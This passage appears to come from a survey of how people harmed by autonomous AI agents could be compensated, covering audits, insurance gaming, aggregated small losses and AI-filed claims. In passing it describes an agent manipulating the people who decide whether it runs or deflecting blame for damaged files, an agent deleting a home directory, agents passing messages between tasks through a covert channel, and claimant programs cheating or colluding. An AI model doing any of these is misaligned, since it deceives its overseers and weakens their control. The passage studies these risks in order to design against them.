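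The hardware can prove which model ran and how much computing it used, but not whether it harmed anyone. To establish harm, the paper relies on an audit or a court-like process whose findings people can challenge. According to the paper, the scheme suits only cases where somebody can credibly establish the outcome, such as whether a power grid stayed up. When no outcome is available to check opinions about how an agent will behave, the paper uses peer prediction.

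Chandra and colleagues prove three main results:

- Nobody gains by paying into the pool they disagree with. This always holds for people the agent would harm. For supporters, it holds if their payment, plus the bonus they would receive if the agent didn't run, is no more than the agent is worth to them.
- Paying early is at least as good as paying late, provided other people don't react to the timing. If the agent doesn't run, everyone gets their money back, and early payers get a larger bonus.
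- In a suitably chosen equilibrium, the agent starts exactly when the square-root rule, applied to people's true values, favours it by the required margin.

The third result assumes that everyone knows everyone else's values and, following earlier work, that people are willing to pay up to their full value. An adjudicator trying to discover C's loss can't assume either.

It is also hard to infer losses from payments, because objectors lose what they paid when the agent runs. An objector who expects the agent to run anyway would do better to pay a token amount, which still qualifies them for compensation. The theorem about choosing the right pool therefore lets us infer which side C is on, but not whether C stands to lose 5 or 50.

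The scheme excludes catastrophic and irreversible harm, so it would not cover an agent's permanent deletion of a family's only photographs. An outside safety assessment sets a ceiling on the agent's computing, and no amount of support can raise it. The paper describes shared scientific computing and power grid management as good uses, and personal assistants and weapons as bad ones.

The main open problem is that an agent might influence the people who decide whether it may run. The data store's agent could be unusually careful just before each vote, or persuade users that something else had damaged their files. Traditional research on public goods doesn't address this problem, because a proposed bridge can't influence the vote on its funding. Basing compensation on an independent finding of harm, instead of on users' opinions, limits what the agent could gain, but Chandra and colleagues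 don't claim that this solves the problem.

### Misleading an agent that serves several people

People can also manipulate an agent. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a machine that learns what people want by watching what they do. A single user and the machine both benefit if it learns correctly, but when there are several users, each has a reason to mislead the machine because it will compromise between them.

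They applied a theorem by Allan Gibbard. Roughly, if there are more than two possible outcomes and no single person decides, any rule for combining people's preferences will sometimes reward someone for misrepresenting theirs. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule avoids this by using payments, but these games have none. In a simulation with two people and a robot on a grid, the researchers found cases where one person did best by taking a different route from the one they preferred.

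A follow-up paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), showed that a computer can quickly work out the most effective misleading behaviour, at least against a common family of learning methods, so users can't rely on manipulation being too complicated. The paper compares this to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that pranksters taught to make racist comments within a day by feeding it extreme examples.

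The remedy is to learn from behaviour that has real consequences for the person. In the follow-up's example, three people vote between three options. If voting has no direct effect on the voter, a third of possible preferences give someone a reason to vote dishonestly. If the direct effect matters as much to the voter as the result, the share falls to a ninth.

An agent in the data store might estimate the value of C's index from how often C opens it. C could easily inflate that estimate with a script that opens the index every minute. C's spending on backups would be harder to fake, but it would mostly show how much C is willing to pay to avoid losing the index.

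Operators may also mislead insurers by insuring a reliable model and running a worse one. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, proves that no finite penalty can deter a profitable misreport that the insurer has no chance of detecting. The audit condition for claimants implies the same.

### Many small losses

Agents can affect so many people that tiny losses add up. Suppose one agent causes 10,000 people to lose 3 each, for a total of 30,000. Audits can still work for individual losses this small. With a fine of 50 for a false claim, checking 5.7% of claims is enough to deter people from inventing a loss of 3. If each audit costs 8, auditing costs about 0.45 per claim.

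The larger obstacle is the claimant's time, since few people will spend an hour recovering $3. Bringing claims together would help, but Anthropic's commercial terms rule out class actions. OpenAI's older terms do too, although they allow arbitration in batches of up to 50 similar claims, so all 10,000 claims would take 200 batches.

A fixed payout suits small losses better than large ones. If true losses range from 1 to 5, paying everyone 3 leaves nobody more than 2 short, and measuring each loss would cost more than that. An adjudicator could reserve individual assessments for people who can show an unusually large loss.

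Rules that require asking everyone before the agent acts do much worse. If the operator would gain 40,000 and each of 10,000 people would lose 3, the compensating version of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule would pay each person 10,003. The payments would exceed the operator's gain by almost 100 million. Even if they could be funded, the attention people spend reading the requests could be worth more than the money they would lose from the action.

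A rule that ignores small losses also encourages operators to divide large ones. In an example by Chen, an insurance contract charges an operator half of any refunds its agent issues above $100 per account. The operator pays nothing if its agent spreads $300 of refunds equally over three accounts. Chen proposes adding up everything under the same operator's control. If the charge were half the combined amount, the operator would pay $150 however its agent divided the refunds.

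### Strangers who don't know they were harmed

All the mechanisms that rely on reports depend on people knowing that an agent might harm them or already has. Strangers may not know this, so a scheme to compensate them has to begin with the agent's records.

The scheme that Hua and colleagues propose doesn't pay strangers, but its records could help identify them. A structured record of an email or a payment shows who received it. Records of more general commands are less informative. In one incident that Hua and colleagues describe, an agent got the location of a folder wrong and deleted a user's home directory. A log could contain the delete command without listing any of the files it destroyed.

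Operators can also contact victims themselves. OpenAI said it had notified affected organisations after the Hugging Face attack, according to IBTimes UK, but outsiders can't easily tell whether an operator's list of victims is complete. An adjudicator could test an operator by secretly keeping its own accounts in shared systems. If an agent damaged ten of these accounts and the operator reported only six, the adjudicator could roughly estimate how many other victims the operator had missed. This would work for harm to data stores and online services, but not for harm to pedestrians.

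### When software writes the claim

AI can reduce the number of losses that go unclaimed, because a person's own software could notice a small loss and claim it within seconds. But it makes false claims just as easy to file. Filing would also take so little effort that a claim would no longer suggest a large loss. Requiring claimants to post bonds, as in verifiable agent insurance, can replace some of the deterrent that effort provided, if honest people can afford the bonds.

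Adjudicators should also be careful about relying on people's reluctance to lie. In Henderson's coin-flip experiment, most people stayed honest even though cheating paid on average, but a program told to maximise its owner's payment would cheat. If most claimants use such programs, adjudicators need the full audit rate from the formula. AI-generated evidence also makes each audit harder.

Comparing claims with each other becomes less useful if the same model writes many of them. Two reports may agree because the model describes every outage in the same way. The adjudicator then learns nothing about the outage from their agreement, and a bonus for agreement would reward claimants for using a popular model.

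Programs might also collude more easily than people. Hua and colleagues mention OpenAI agents that exchanged messages between separate tasks through a repository meant for downloading software. If claimants' agents found a similar channel, they could coordinate the false reports that make collusion profitable under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule.

However, software could make some truthful mechanisms work better. Under the random-offer rule, C may not notice that exaggerating costs money, but a program that calculates the best amount to report would find that it is C's true loss. The program would still have to learn from C what that loss is.
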